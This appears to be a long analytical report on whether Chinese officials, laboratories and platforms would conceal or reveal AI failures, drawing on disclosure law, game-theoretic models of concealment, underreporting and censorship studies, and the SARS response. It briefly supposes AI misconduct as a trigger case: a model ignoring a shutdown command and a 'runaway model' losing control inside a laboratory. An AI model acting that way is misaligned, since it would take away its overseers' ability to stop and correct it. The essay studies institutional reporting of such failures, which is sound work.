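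Some provisions favour disclosure. The State Secrets Law requires the release of anything that other laws require to be public, and the Emergency Response Law requires prompt release of information about emergencies. If the failure injured people outside the laboratory, officials would have a weak legal case for hiding the injuries. They could still publish a short notice about the casualties and classify the cause. If it injured nobody outside, they might never treat it as an emergency, so the duty to publish would not apply.

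Secrecy would mainly keep the details from the public and foreign governments. The central authorities could still learn of the incident, since officials can send classified reports up the reporting chain.

### Campaigns against AI-made fakes

AI has made disasters easy to fake, which gives the police a stronger reason to pursue rumours. On 24 November 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published ten cases of AI-made rumours as part of its "Clean Internet 2026" campaign. *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (Global Times, 2026) describes six of them. One was a fake video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking apart while people fled. A user surnamed Ma had made it and added a caption advising people to stay at home. The police took "criminal compulsory measures" against Ma, a term that covers detention and bail before trial.

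Of the six cases, only the bridge involved a disaster. Another user posed as a police officer, and others faked a production line for toxic rice, a rare-earth smuggling case, an entertainer's posts and a public figure's appearance in sales broadcasts. The police took criminal measures against Ma and the user who posed as an officer, and imposed administrative penalties on the other four.

Huanqiu's *利用AI造谣扰乱视听 联动整治维护网络清朗* (2025) reports that people used AI after an earthquake in Xinjiang to produce pictures that did not match the damage, and that others invented school fires in three provinces. It also reports that false posts about a landslide in Sichuan that month, some of them recycled from old news, seriously hampered rescue work. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 836* summarises ten earlier cases that Sichuan police released in July 2024, including an invented landslide said to have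 killed eight people and an exaggerated account of a real earthquake.

It is harder to tell how much harm the fakes did in 2026. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* links fakes about floods to disrupted emergency work, and a companion OECD entry also reports damage to companies' reputations and share prices. Both summaries are machine-written, and neither gives details of any case. Still, rescuers who go to the wrong place lose time, and a government has a duty to respond to convincing fakes during a flood.

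The campaigns also give officials and companies an easy way to dismiss a genuine video. If footage showed a delivery robot running into a crowd, the manufacturer could call it AI-generated, and platforms would have good reason to delete it while they waited for the police. None of the cases described here involves genuine footage that the police mistook for a fake. This is weak evidence that such mistakes don't happen, because the police choose which cases to publish and would be unlikely to publicize their own errors.

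How serious this risk is depends on whether outsiders can check what happened. Anyone near Zhangjiajie could see that the bridge was still standing, and a crash on a city street has witnesses. A leaked screen recording of a model ignoring a shutdown command would be much easier to discredit, because only the laboratory could authenticate it.

### Insiders who report, and insiders who go to the press

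Chinese law gives some protection to an employee who takes a concern to the authorities. Under Article 9 of the Emergency Response Law, anyone may complain to the government about people who fail in their emergency duties. The authorities must investigate, tell the complainant what they found, keep the complainant's details confidential and protect their lawful rights. The general duty to report emergencies also covers signs that one may be coming, so an engineer who reported a dangerous model could argue that the law required it.

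The revised punishments law adds some protection against reprisals. Threatening or retaliating against a witness is an offence, punishable by up to ten days' detention in serious cases, and police must punish other violations more heavily if the offender retaliated against an informant. These rules help an engineer whose manager turns violent, but they do little if the manager cancels a promotion instead, because that is not a public-order offence.

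These protections cover reports to the authorities, and an insider who talks to a journalist or posts online loses them. Kelley's remark that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection is fair for disclosures to the press but too strong for reports to the authorities, which are protected at least on paper.

Even a private message can lead to a disciplinary accusation. China Media Project reports that the disciplinary office of a Wuhan hospital accused Ai Fen, the head of its emergency department, of "manufacturing rumors" after she sent a colleague a photo of a patient's diagnostic report. Senior officials can also be punished for what they share. In February 2020, the city of Nanning removed its health chief for sending "untrue" information about the epidemic. According to the advocacy magazine Bitter Winter, the public notice did not include the information, so outsiders could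 not judge whether it was false.

### Where the texts leave discretion

The police have the most discretion over rumours. Under the revised punishments law, a county police bureau decides whether to detain someone, and a neighbourhood station can impose a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, the maximum for a rumour. The police therefore decide whether a post was false, whether its author meant harm and what the penalty should be. They also decide whether an adult facing detention gets a hearing. People have a right to a hearing before a fine of 4,000 yuan or more, but adults have no such right before ten days' detention.

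NPC Observer lists detention hearings and the vagueness of some offences among the main issues in the law's revision, and The East is Read's *Law professors attempt to push back expansion of police powers* reports that the first draft, released in 2023, caused an outcry among academics and the wider public. Chinese speech rules are often criticised as vague. Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, quoted by VOA (2020), called a set of online content rules from that year "distressingly vague and easily abused".

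Police face some internal limits when setting penalties. The Ministry of Public Security has set standards for what counts as minor or serious in 103 kinds of violation, and police in Gansu province have told their officers to keep applying them under the new law. These standards should make penalties more consistent, but they apply only after an officer has decided that a post was a rumour.

People can challenge a penalty by asking for an official review or suing the police. While they do so, they can ask to postpone the detention if they find a guarantor or pay a deposit of 200 yuan per day of detention. The police grant the request if they think the person poses no danger to society.

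## Models of concealment by officials

The law gives local officials considerable discretion over whether to treat an AI failure as an emergency and whom to tell about it. Economists and political scientists have modelled when subordinates with this kind of discretion will hide a failure from the centre, and when the centre will let journalists uncover what subordinates have hidden.

### The cadre's choice

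Consider a cadre, meaning a Party or government official whose career depends on evaluation by superiors. A disaster has happened in the cadre's county, and the superiors do not know about it yet. Let c be the career cost of admitting the disaster, k the added punishment for a cover-up, and q the chance that a cover-up comes to light. Admitting the disaster costs c for certain. Hiding it costs c + k if the truth comes out and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected cost is q(c + k). Hiding pays when

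q(c + k) < c, which is the same as q < c/(c + k).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty for reporting is c = 10 and the extra penalty for being caught hiding is k = 30. The cadre then does better to report if the chance of exposure is above 10/40, or 25%. At 20%, hiding has an expected penalty of 8, less than the 10 for reporting, so the cadre keeps quiet. At 30%, the expected penalty rises to 12, so the cadre reports.

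The centre can lower the threshold by punishing cover-ups more harshly (raising k) or by treating honest officials more gently (lowering c). Either doubling k to 60 or halving c to 5 lowers the threshold to about 0.14, because only the ratio of k to c matters. The centre has used the first approach by punishing officials for concealment as well as for the disaster itself, as it did after the 2021 floods in Zhengzhou. It has used the second in the CAC's Measures, which can lower c for companies that report on time and limit the damage.

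The formula leaves out time. A cadre who expects to move to another post before anyone finds out has more reason to hide a failure. But a hidden failure may grow until nobody can hide it, and a cadre who expects that should treat q as close to 1.

### Losses along the reporting chain

News of an incident at a company normally reaches Beijing only if the company, the county, the city and the province each pass it on. If each does so with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the news reaches Beijing about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the central government misses more than half of incidents even though each office reports most of them. In practice, the decisions are not independent. A city takes a bigger risk by withholding a report that the county has already put in writing, and officials who fear the same superior may all withhold the news.

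A direct line from the company to Beijing, like the online network that lets hospitals report diseases to the national level, removes three of the four decisions. This raises the chance of success from 41% to 80%, but no higher, because the company must still choose to use the line. The line can also encourage the offices it bypasses to report. A county official who suspects that Beijing already knows faces a higher q, and in the example above, an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough to make reporting the better choice.

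*Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016), an article in The China Quarterly, argues that the Party has responded to falsified data on local governments' performance by having higher authorities get the raw data directly instead of waiting for lower officials to pass it up. According to the article, this method should improve key performance data in the long term but is less reliable for some other kinds of data. For an AI failure, the raw data would be the developer's logs, which central authorities could not read without the company's help.

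The Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 is an extreme case of a failed reporting chain. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in the preliminary draft *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, list 22 provinces that all overstated their 1958 grain harvest, by 13% in Jilin and by about 308% in Shandong. To work out who knew what, they compared how much grain the centre chose to move out of each province with how much provincial officials chose to sell back to hungry peasants. By 1959 provinces were selling back more grain where the famine was worse, but the centre's transfers showed no such pattern until 1961.

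This evidence shows when the centre responded more reliably than when it learned of the problem. Internal reports continued through those years, and Mao could have received warnings and disbelieved them. Fan and colleagues put much of the blame on officials who told Mao what he hoped to hear after he had punished cautious colleagues. They draw on a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which a worker slants reports towards the boss's existing opinion. Prendergast's boss allows for this, but Mao apparently did not. Here c includes the penalty for contradicting a superior, which can be high even when the cadre has done nothing wrong. An official with bad news about an AI project that national leaders have praised could face a similar penalty.

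### When two officials know

Officials find it harder to hide an event when someone else can report it. *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* (Miao, Noe and Yan, 2024) models this using the secret memorials that senior provincial officials sent to the emperor in locked boxes during the Qing dynasty. Two officials see a disaster, and each decides separately whether to report it. If both stay silent and no other informant exposes them, each receives the full reward, u. If both report, each receives a smaller reward, d. An official who reports while the other stays silent receives b, which lies between d and u. Officials whose silence comes to light receive nothing.

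The pair gains from a joint cover-up when the chance of exposure is below (u − d)/u. This is the same as the cadre's threshold, with c = u − d and k = d. However, each official can gain by informing on the other, so in a single encounter the cover-up holds only when the chance of exposure is at or below (u − b)/u, where b is the payoff from informing. With the earlier illustration's values of u = 40 and d = 30, setting b at 35 lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.125.

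Long partnerships and leaks reverse much of that gain. In a numerical example from Miao and colleagues, the limit for a single encounter is 0.30. If the officials serve together for two periods, with a 15% chance that future colleagues learn who informed, the limit rises to 0.46 in the first period and 0.39 in the second. If the chance of a leak is 50%, the limits are 0.50 and 0.45.

The historical record fits the model reasonably well. Local histories record 6,898 disasters in the sample from 1723 to 1909, and officials failed to report 3,775 of them (54.7%) to the emperor, though another passage in the paper gives 46%. Concealment was 2.5 percentage points more likely for each additional year until the officials' next evaluation. Some of the unreported disasters may have been too small to mention or unknown to the provincial governor, but the paper tests both explanations and concludes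 that collusion still mattered. Qing governors are a distant comparison, but officials in a Chinese city and the AI company based there also expect to deal with each other for years, and an engineer who informs on an employer may worry that the next employer will hear about it.

### Why rulers permit some bad news

A ruler who distrusts officials' reports can let journalists check on them. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) model a dictator who has trouble seeing how well bureaucrats perform. Free media would reveal their performance but would also inform citizens who might rebel. The model predicts freer media where natural resources are scarce, because a dictator who depends on a productive economy needs better government than one who lives off oil. Their data, which follow many countries over time, show less media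 freedom in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, still describe censorship as reducing bureaucratic efficiency.

China has less press freedom than this model would predict for a country that does not depend on oil exports. Freedom House ranked it 181st of 195 countries for press freedom in 2007, below Saudi Arabia and Russia, as Lorentzen noted in *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009). This may be partly because China's leaders can learn bad news from party inspectors, the police and internal reports instead of the press, without the public finding out. Lorentzen also objects that the model treats media freedom as all or nothing, while Chinese censors permit some stories and stop others.

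Lorentzen's model of that in-between policy has a central government, many local officials and the community each official governs. Corruption makes a bad outcome in a community more likely, and so do national conditions such as slow growth, which nobody can observe directly. Journalists report bad outcomes up to a limit the government sets in advance, and the government punishes the officials they expose. Unhappy communities look at the total amount of bad news and revolt if they think enough others are unhappy too.

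Suppose journalists may report bad outcomes in at most 20% of communities. If 15% are doing badly, journalists report every case and the public learns the true figure. If 50% are doing badly, the public learns only that the true figure is at least 20%. Officials still have a reason to behave, because journalists report two-fifths of the bad outcomes. Lorentzen proves that, under some conditions, a low enough limit keeps officials honest and prevents any revolt. This policy suits a government best when corruption does it serious harm, it has a great deal to lose by losing power, and its other ways of monitoring officials are weak.

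In the published version of Lorentzen's model, *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), the government permits less reporting when social tension is higher, and it may also permit less because of sources it can't control, such as the internet. The same AI failure should therefore get more coverage in a calm year than in a tense one. This also hurts the centre, because officials are less likely to be exposed when more is going wrong. In the example, an official's chance of exposure in the press (q) falls from 100% to 40% as bad outcomes spread.

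The Chinese cases behind the model date from the 1990s and 2000s. In 2007 a television journalist exposed brick kilns in Shanxi that had enslaved as many as a thousand people, and in 2008 magazines investigated why so many schools had collapsed in the Sichuan earthquake. Both times the Central Propaganda Department let reporters work for a while and then restricted them. An editor told Lorentzen that officials step in because later articles tend to move from the bare facts to the underlying causes. If officials restricted coverage of an AI failure at the same stage, reports might name the company and the victims without explaining what the AI model did.

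Lorentzen concedes that few governments could run such a policy. Censors must be able to stop reporting quickly at the chosen level, and the government must resist censoring more than it had planned. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2015), in *State Censorship*, give a reason to doubt that it would. In their model, a ruler would gain from a binding promise to censor slightly less, because citizens would then be less inclined to take an absence of news as a sign of bad news. Without such a promise, the ruler censors more. Governments also have less precise control in practice than in Lorentzen's model. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of the research, finds that private companies and platforms do much of the censoring, often deleting material in advance because the rules are vague. Companies that are unsure of the limits will probably censor more than the government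 requires.

In Lorentzen's model, censorship also deprives the government of information about local failures, because it learns of them only from published news. China's internal reports partly solve that problem, so strict public censorship has fewer drawbacks for Beijing than the model implies.

### Exposure in the four types of AI failure

The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person independently has a 3% chance of getting the news to higher authorities. If five engineers know, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, well below the illustrative threshold of 0.25. Ten people are enough to pass the threshold, and with 50 the chance is 78%.

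In this model, a loss of control inside a laboratory is the failure most likely to stay hidden. The penalty for concealing it, k, is probably low too, since the Measures impose heavier penalties for concealment only when the consequences are serious. If k were 5 instead of 30, and the loss from admitting the incident, c, were still 10, concealment would be the better choice until the chance of exposure reached 67%. For a harmless incident c might also be small, which would favour reporting, but a laboratory could still fear that regulators would suspend its work.

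A failure in a consumer product, such as a self-driving car that hits pedestrians, has many witnesses, so local officials would gain little by hiding the crash. But the software's role in the crash is recorded only in the manufacturer's logs. For that role, q is much lower, and officials may play it down unless central investigators take over the case.

q is close to 1 for an outage of an AI service. A data breach may stay secret until the thief offers the records for sale, so a company may be tempted to wait and see.

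When attackers misuse a model, q depends mostly on the victim. A Chinese bank might prefer to keep a theft quiet, and local officials could help it do so, but a foreign victim is free to publish the details.

### Private firms and a secretive centre

In the models of official reporting, the person who hides bad news is an official whom the ruler can promote or punish. But the first to know of an AI failure will often be a private company, which risks losing customers, investors and licences and may care more about these than about any fine. The formula still applies to a company, but Beijing has less influence over c. A company that runs a social media platform might even lower q by removing posts about its own failure. Talgatova cites a Russian study in which private media firms removed anti-government advertisements without explicit orders, though they did so to protect themselves from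 the state.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, like Lorentzen, assume that the centre benefits from learning about local failures and worries about how the public will react. They do not consider a failure that embarrasses the centre itself, such as an accident in a national AI programme. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) comes closer to this case. It models dictators who stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent, and who can use propaganda, censor independent media or buy the silence of well-informed elites. *Controlling China's Digital Ecosystem* (Pan, 2022) describes the Party deleting posts and producing its own content to "guide" the public after sudden events.

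If the central government wants secrecy, a better reporting chain may not help the public. Beijing would learn of the failure sooner through a direct line, and censors could start work before most people had heard of it. None of these models includes foreign governments, so a high chance that Beijing finds out is a poor guide to whether it would warn them.

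## Statistical studies of underreporting and censorship

In the models, officials hide a failure when exposure is unlikely and honesty would hurt them. Economists have tested this prediction on air pollution and workplace deaths, where concealment can leave traces in official figures. Political scientists have studied censorship by copying social media posts before anyone could delete them. None of these studies is about AI, but the local officials and online platforms they cover resemble those that would handle an AI failure.

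### Air-quality readings

In the 2000s Chinese cities reported their own air pollution readings and earned credit for each "blue-sky day", a day when an official pollution index stayed below 100. Air quality made up 20 points of a city's yearly environmental grade. From 2006 to 2010 a city got all 20 if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. In between, the score was 20 × (p − 30%)/55%, where p was the share of blue-sky days. A city with 60% got about 11 points, and one more blue-sky day would have added about a tenth of a point.

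Officials therefore had a reason to lower readings that fell just on the wrong side of the cut-off. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) looked for signs of this in confidential daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. No city can control its pollution to an exact figure, so unaltered readings should spread smoothly across the cut-off. Temporarily closing factories would lower many readings but should not cause a sudden break there. About half of the cities had such a break for PM10, the fine airborne particles that usually determined the index. The paper found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the index. Suspicious readings were most common on clear days with little wind, when a false figure was hardest to notice.

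Ghanem and Zhang had no independent measurements for most of these cities and years, so they called their evidence suggestive. Their test also detects cheating only near the cut-off. If a city lowered every reading by 20%, its figures would show no break.

A better test became possible when the central government connected the cities' monitoring stations to a national network, mostly in 2012 and 2013. Before that, a local environmental bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number. The new network sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time, and it raised an alert when neighbouring stations' readings were inconsistent. The instruments for measuring PM10 stayed the same. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after each city switched.

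Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The researchers used the later data to correct the earlier figures and estimated that true levels before the switch were about 29% higher than reported. Nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide readings did not clearly change.

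Of the 74 cities that the researchers could study individually, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and 12 had an estimated jump of more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities underreported more, but underreporting had no clear connection with a measure of local corruption. This fits the model of the cadre's choice, in which officials conceal more when they have more to lose from the truth.

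The switch also required more hours of data for each daily figure, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this could not explain the jump. The other 49 cities are harder to judge because they had reported no PM10 readings for more than two months before they switched. Some cities had suspended reporting while they installed and tested new equipment.

Bad data had also affected how people protected themselves. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled right after the switch to the new monitoring network. Publicity around the network may have caused some of that increase, so the study doesn't show how much was due to the higher readings.

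Local officials' incentives were much the same immediately after the switch, but their reports became more accurate because they could no longer edit the numbers before Beijing saw them.

Some officials then interfered with the monitors. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into air-quality detectors, among other sabotage. China's top court and prosecutors later made such tampering a crime. Blocking a detector takes more effort than changing a number in a report, and it leaves physical evidence.

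The nearest equivalent for AI would be a system that automatically sent a developer's logs to the regulator. It would work best for failures that software can recognise, such as outages. Loss of control has no standard measure comparable to a PM10 reading, and a developer could explain away a strange log entry as a test. Regulators would also have nothing like the satellite data to check the logs against.

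### Deaths at work

Political connections can protect a company from safety regulators. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of those at unconnected ones. The pattern also held within individual companies over time. Connected companies had a lower rate of reported major safety violations than unconnected ones in years without a fatal accident, but the same rate in years with one.

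The most likely explanation is that officials overlooked violations at connected companies until someone died. If so, a near miss at a well-connected AI laboratory would probably go unrecorded too. However, companies that plan to take risks may seek out connections, so the connections may not cause all of the extra deaths. If connected companies also hid some deaths, the real gap would be wider than the study found.

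The gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion. The targets may have saved lives, or officials may have reported fewer of the deaths. The same two economists also found that reported accidental deaths clustered just below the "death ceilings", the limits China set for such deaths. Better safety would lower the total, but it is unlikely to produce that clustering. Officials probably left out at least some deaths or moved them to another category.

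If Beijing set similar targets for AI incidents, it should expect the same response. A city limited to five serious AI incidents a year would have a strong reason to classify the sixth as something else, and AI failures are easy to reclassify. For instance, a fatal crash involving a self-driving car could be recorded as an ordinary traffic accident.

### What censors remove

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) counted deleted posts by downloading posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and checking repeatedly which had disappeared. Their main collection held about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. In the cases the researchers timed, including a crash on the Shanghai subway, most deletions came within 24 hours.

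The researchers then identified the events behind 87 bursts of discussion. For each burst, they compared the percentage of posts that censors deleted during it with the percentage deleted on the same topic at other times. The deletion rate during bursts was on average 27 percentage points higher for events with "collective action potential", 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news. The first category covered protests and organised crowds, people who had organised them before, and nationalist causes that had led to protests. During bursts in this category, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it.

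Two of the heavily censored bursts of posts were about health scares. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that iodine in salt protected people from radiation led to panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors removed many posts about the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the Chinese state. They also removed posts about children sickened by lead from battery factories. Villagers had gathered at one factory to demand answers. An AI failure could cause similar panic or protest. A fault in a bank's systems could start a rush to withdraw cash, and the families of patients harmed by a medical model could gather outside the hospital.

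This method missed anything that websites blocked before publication. For a second study, *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites in 2013. Each account submitted one post about a collective-action event and one about another current topic. One of the two, chosen at random, criticised the government, and the other supported it. Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Criticising the government made no clear difference.

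The experiment also found that 66 of the 100 sites automatically held at least some posts for review, and that about a quarter of all submissions were held and never published. Government-run sites held the most posts. The automatic filters worked poorly and, if anything, caught slightly more posts that supported the government, since supporters and critics use many of the same words. Human censors made the decisions that followed the pattern.

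The experiment covered only four collective-action events: a protest over land, the funeral of a Tibetan protester, an album by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and a deadly clash in Xinjiang. None was an accident, so the results are a better guide to how censors treat unrest after a disaster than to how they treat news of the disaster itself.

Other researchers doubt that censors are so tolerant of criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that many posts in the 2013 study coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked for criticism of its policy proposals. Censors had little reason to delete criticism that the government had requested, so the sample could make them look more tolerant than they were. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky recommended a more conservative version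 of the original claim. Their objection is weaker against the experiment, in which the researchers wrote the posts themselves. But some of its topics, such as fines for running yellow lights, were also policy questions where officials could easily tolerate complaints.

Censorship also seems to depend on the type of criticism. In a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) found that censors tended to tolerate criticism of the government's performance but block challenges to the Party's leading role. Censorship was far more likely when a text contained both. The sample was small, and people may act differently at work than their survey answers suggest. Still, the same distinction could plausibly apply to AI incidents. A complaint that inspectors had missed a fault in a delivery robot might survive, while one that blamed the Party's rule for the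 fault probably would not.

Automatic blocking can be much less selective. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent test messages through WeChat and found that the app blocked many combinations of words about the virus, including neutral references to government policy. These tests can show that a phrase is blocked, but usually not who decided to block it or why.

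Censors can also guide coverage instead of deleting it. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives and found that propaganda officials had come to ban fewer reports and guide more of them. The change was uneven, and local leaders had more reason than the centre to hide bad news. Since outsiders see only leaked directives, the collection may overrepresent controversial ones. A count of deleted posts would miss guidance, because reports that follow the official line stay online.

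*Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes "economic censorship", in which state-owned enterprises or large private companies press the state to suppress negative reports. A leading AI developer would be well placed to do this, and could do it before anyone had organised a protest.

After an AI failure, censors would most likely act hardest when people gathered, panicked or challenged the Party. Scattered users' complaints about a technical fault would probably stay online longer, unless the company had influential friends. The two studies by King and colleagues used posts from 2011 and 2013, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much censors delete today.

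### What posts reveal to the centre

Beijing can learn from social media about problems that local officials leave out of their reports. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) analysed 13.2 billion posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, which they estimated to be about 95% of everything published there from 2009 to 2013. To their surprise, they found millions of posts about protests and corruption, and the people who wrote them generally kept posting as much as other users did.

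The researchers also tested whether officials could use the posts as an early warning. A simple keyword alarm would have flagged 115 of 130 strikes a day in advance. It would have raised about 104,000 alerts nationwide over three years, each covering one city-level area for one day. But the researchers estimated that people could read all the posts behind those alerts in about 2,080 hours, roughly one person's working year.

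Accidents were much harder to see. The table gives the average number of relevant posts by users in the area where an event took place.

| Event | Day before | Day of the event | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 54.3 | 62.6 | 4.4 |
| Strike | 48.1 | 167.3 | 2.5 |
| Coal mine accident | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The 253 coal mine accidents are the closest comparison to an AI failure, because both are unplanned. On the day of the event, posts about strikes rose to 67 times their usual level, while posts about mine accidents rose to only two and a half times theirs. The list of accidents also came from the state's coal mine safety agency, so we can't tell from the study whether posts would reveal an accident that a mine had successfully hidden.

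Posts about corruption had a similar limitation. Of 200 officials who later faced corruption charges, 67 had appeared in posts mentioning corruption at least two months before the authorities acted. A government that relied on social media would have missed the other 133, or two-thirds of the officials.

The same posts that inform the central government can also help unrest spread. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that communication on social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between cities from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship. Beijing therefore has reasons to read such posts and to remove them, and it can do both if officials see a post before the platform deletes it. If posts about an AI failure disappeared, that would be weak evidence that the central government did not know about the failure.

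### Rare failures and small ones

The findings on career incentives should apply to AI wherever superiors judge local officials by the growth or safety record of the companies they host. The findings on platform control should apply too, since the same platforms would carry news of an AI incident. The statistical methods are harder to transfer because they need many similar events. Ghanem and Zhang's data covered 113 cities over ten years, or up to about 410,000 daily readings. China might have only a handful of severe AI failures in that time, each of a different kind. If outsiders knew of three, they would have no statistical way to tell whether officials had hidden others.

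Officials would also have less experience with AI incidents than with smog or mine accidents. Mayors in 2008 knew exactly how many points they would lose for a smoggy day, but mayors whose cities hosted a runaway model could only guess how their superiors would react. Some officials might report early to share the responsibility, and others might wait until they knew what Beijing wanted to hear. Data on smog and mine accidents can't show which response would be more common.

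Smaller incidents are frequent enough to study, at least for the CAC. Companies have to report data leaks both above and below 10 million people, the threshold at which a leak becomes "major". If the reported counts clustered just below 10 million, the CAC would have reason to suspect manipulation, as Ghanem and Zhang did with blue-sky days. The 1 million threshold would be less useful, because a company that put its count just below it might not file a report at all.

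## SARS and COVID-19

When failures are too rare for statistics, individual disasters are the main evidence. SARS and COVID-19 are documented well enough to show, almost to the day, what each audience learned and when. Both began with a few specialists who noticed something strange and could not yet prove what it was, and an AI failure inside a laboratory might begin the same way.

### SARS, November 2002 to April 2003

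SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) is a coronavirus disease that infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349. Yanzhong Huang, who studies Chinese health policy, reconstructed the official response in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). The earliest known patient fell ill in mid-November 2002 in Foshan, a city in southern China's Guangdong province. Health staff there knew of a "strange disease" by mid-December.

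Officials in Beijing heard about the SARS outbreak fairly soon. Experts from the Ministry of Health arrived in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, on 20 January 2003 and joined a provincial team to investigate. The team's report reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January marked "top secret", so only the bureau's most senior officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals across the province, but most health workers had already left for the Chinese New Year holiday. The secrecy marking also barred Guangdong's health officials from discussing the disease with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong, which soon had its own epidemic.

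The marking followed the rules of the time, under which an infectious disease was a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke first risked prosecution. The ministry informed the World Health Organization (WHO) and other provinces around 7 February. The next day, residents of Guangzhou began to receive text messages about a "deadly flu". On 11 February provincial officials held press conferences and reported 305 cases, while the city government announced that the illness was under control. Twelve days later, after some reports had questioned the official response, provincial propaganda officials stopped the coverage.

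By early March the disease had reached Beijing, where the national legislature was about to install a new government. According to Huang's chapter, city officials hid the scale of the outbreak from both the Party leadership and the public. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their SARS figures from the Ministry of Health until mid-April. On 2 April the cabinet, relying on a briefing from the ministry, declared that SARS was under effective control. By then, national leaders were misleading the public partly because lower-level officials had misinformed them.

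The health minister repeated the claim at a news conference. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, knew it was false and emailed two television stations to accuse the minister of lying. Neither station followed up, but Time magazine published the story on its website on 9 April. Foreign pressure was already building, since the WHO had issued a global warning in mid-March and, in early April, advised travellers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong.

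The government reversed course within two weeks of the Time article. On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, warned officials not to cover up cases. On 20 April the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the capital's official count rose from about 40 cases to more than 300. The government then published daily figures and sent inspectors to 26 provinces to look for unreported cases. By the end of May it had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials.

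Some officials kept adjusting the numbers even then. Huang noted that when senior leaders demanded fewer cases, reported cases soon fell. Some local officials also had to accept personal responsibility for any SARS cases in their area, which gave them a new reason to lie.

### The direct reporting network

After SARS, the government tried to make it harder for officials to hold up news of an outbreak. The State Council's 2003 emergency regulations gave each office in the reporting chain only an hour or two to pass a report upward. But a deadline is little help if an official decides not to report at all, so in 2004 the Ministry of Health also started an online direct reporting network that hospitals could use without going through local government.

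Echowall explains that when a hospital filled in a form on a website, disease control offices at every level, from the county to Beijing, could see the case at once. *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* (Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues, 2017) describes this reporting network a few years before COVID-19. Hospitals had two hours to report the most dangerous diseases, such as plague and cholera, and 24 hours for the rest. They reported about 5 million cases a year. From 2008, software searched the reports for unusual patterns and sent text messages to county disease control staff, who had to investigate.

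The designers also planned for diseases that nobody had seen before. Hospitals had to report any "pneumonia of unknown etiology", meaning unknown cause, if the patient met a few conditions:

- a fever of at least 38°C
- signs of pneumonia on a scan
- a white blood cell count that was normal or low
- no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics

A single case was enough to trigger an alert.

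The network worked fairly well for familiar diseases. Evaluations between 2005 and 2015 found that hospitals failed to report an estimated 4% to 23% of cases of legally notifiable diseases. Reporting of unexplained pneumonia was much worse. In *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019) checked the records of two hospitals in Anhui province for three months in 2016 and found 335 patients who fitted the definition. The hospitals had reported none of them to the national system. When the researchers asked why, doctors in 76% of the interviews said they had never heard of it.

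The hospitals' own procedure was a further obstacle. The network had removed the layers of government above the hospital, but the hospital had similar layers of its own. A doctor had to persuade a supervisor, who took the case to a director. The director decided whether to show it to a committee of experts, and the committee decided whether to file the report. Reporting a case therefore took four decisions, as many as in the reporting chain from a company to Beijing.

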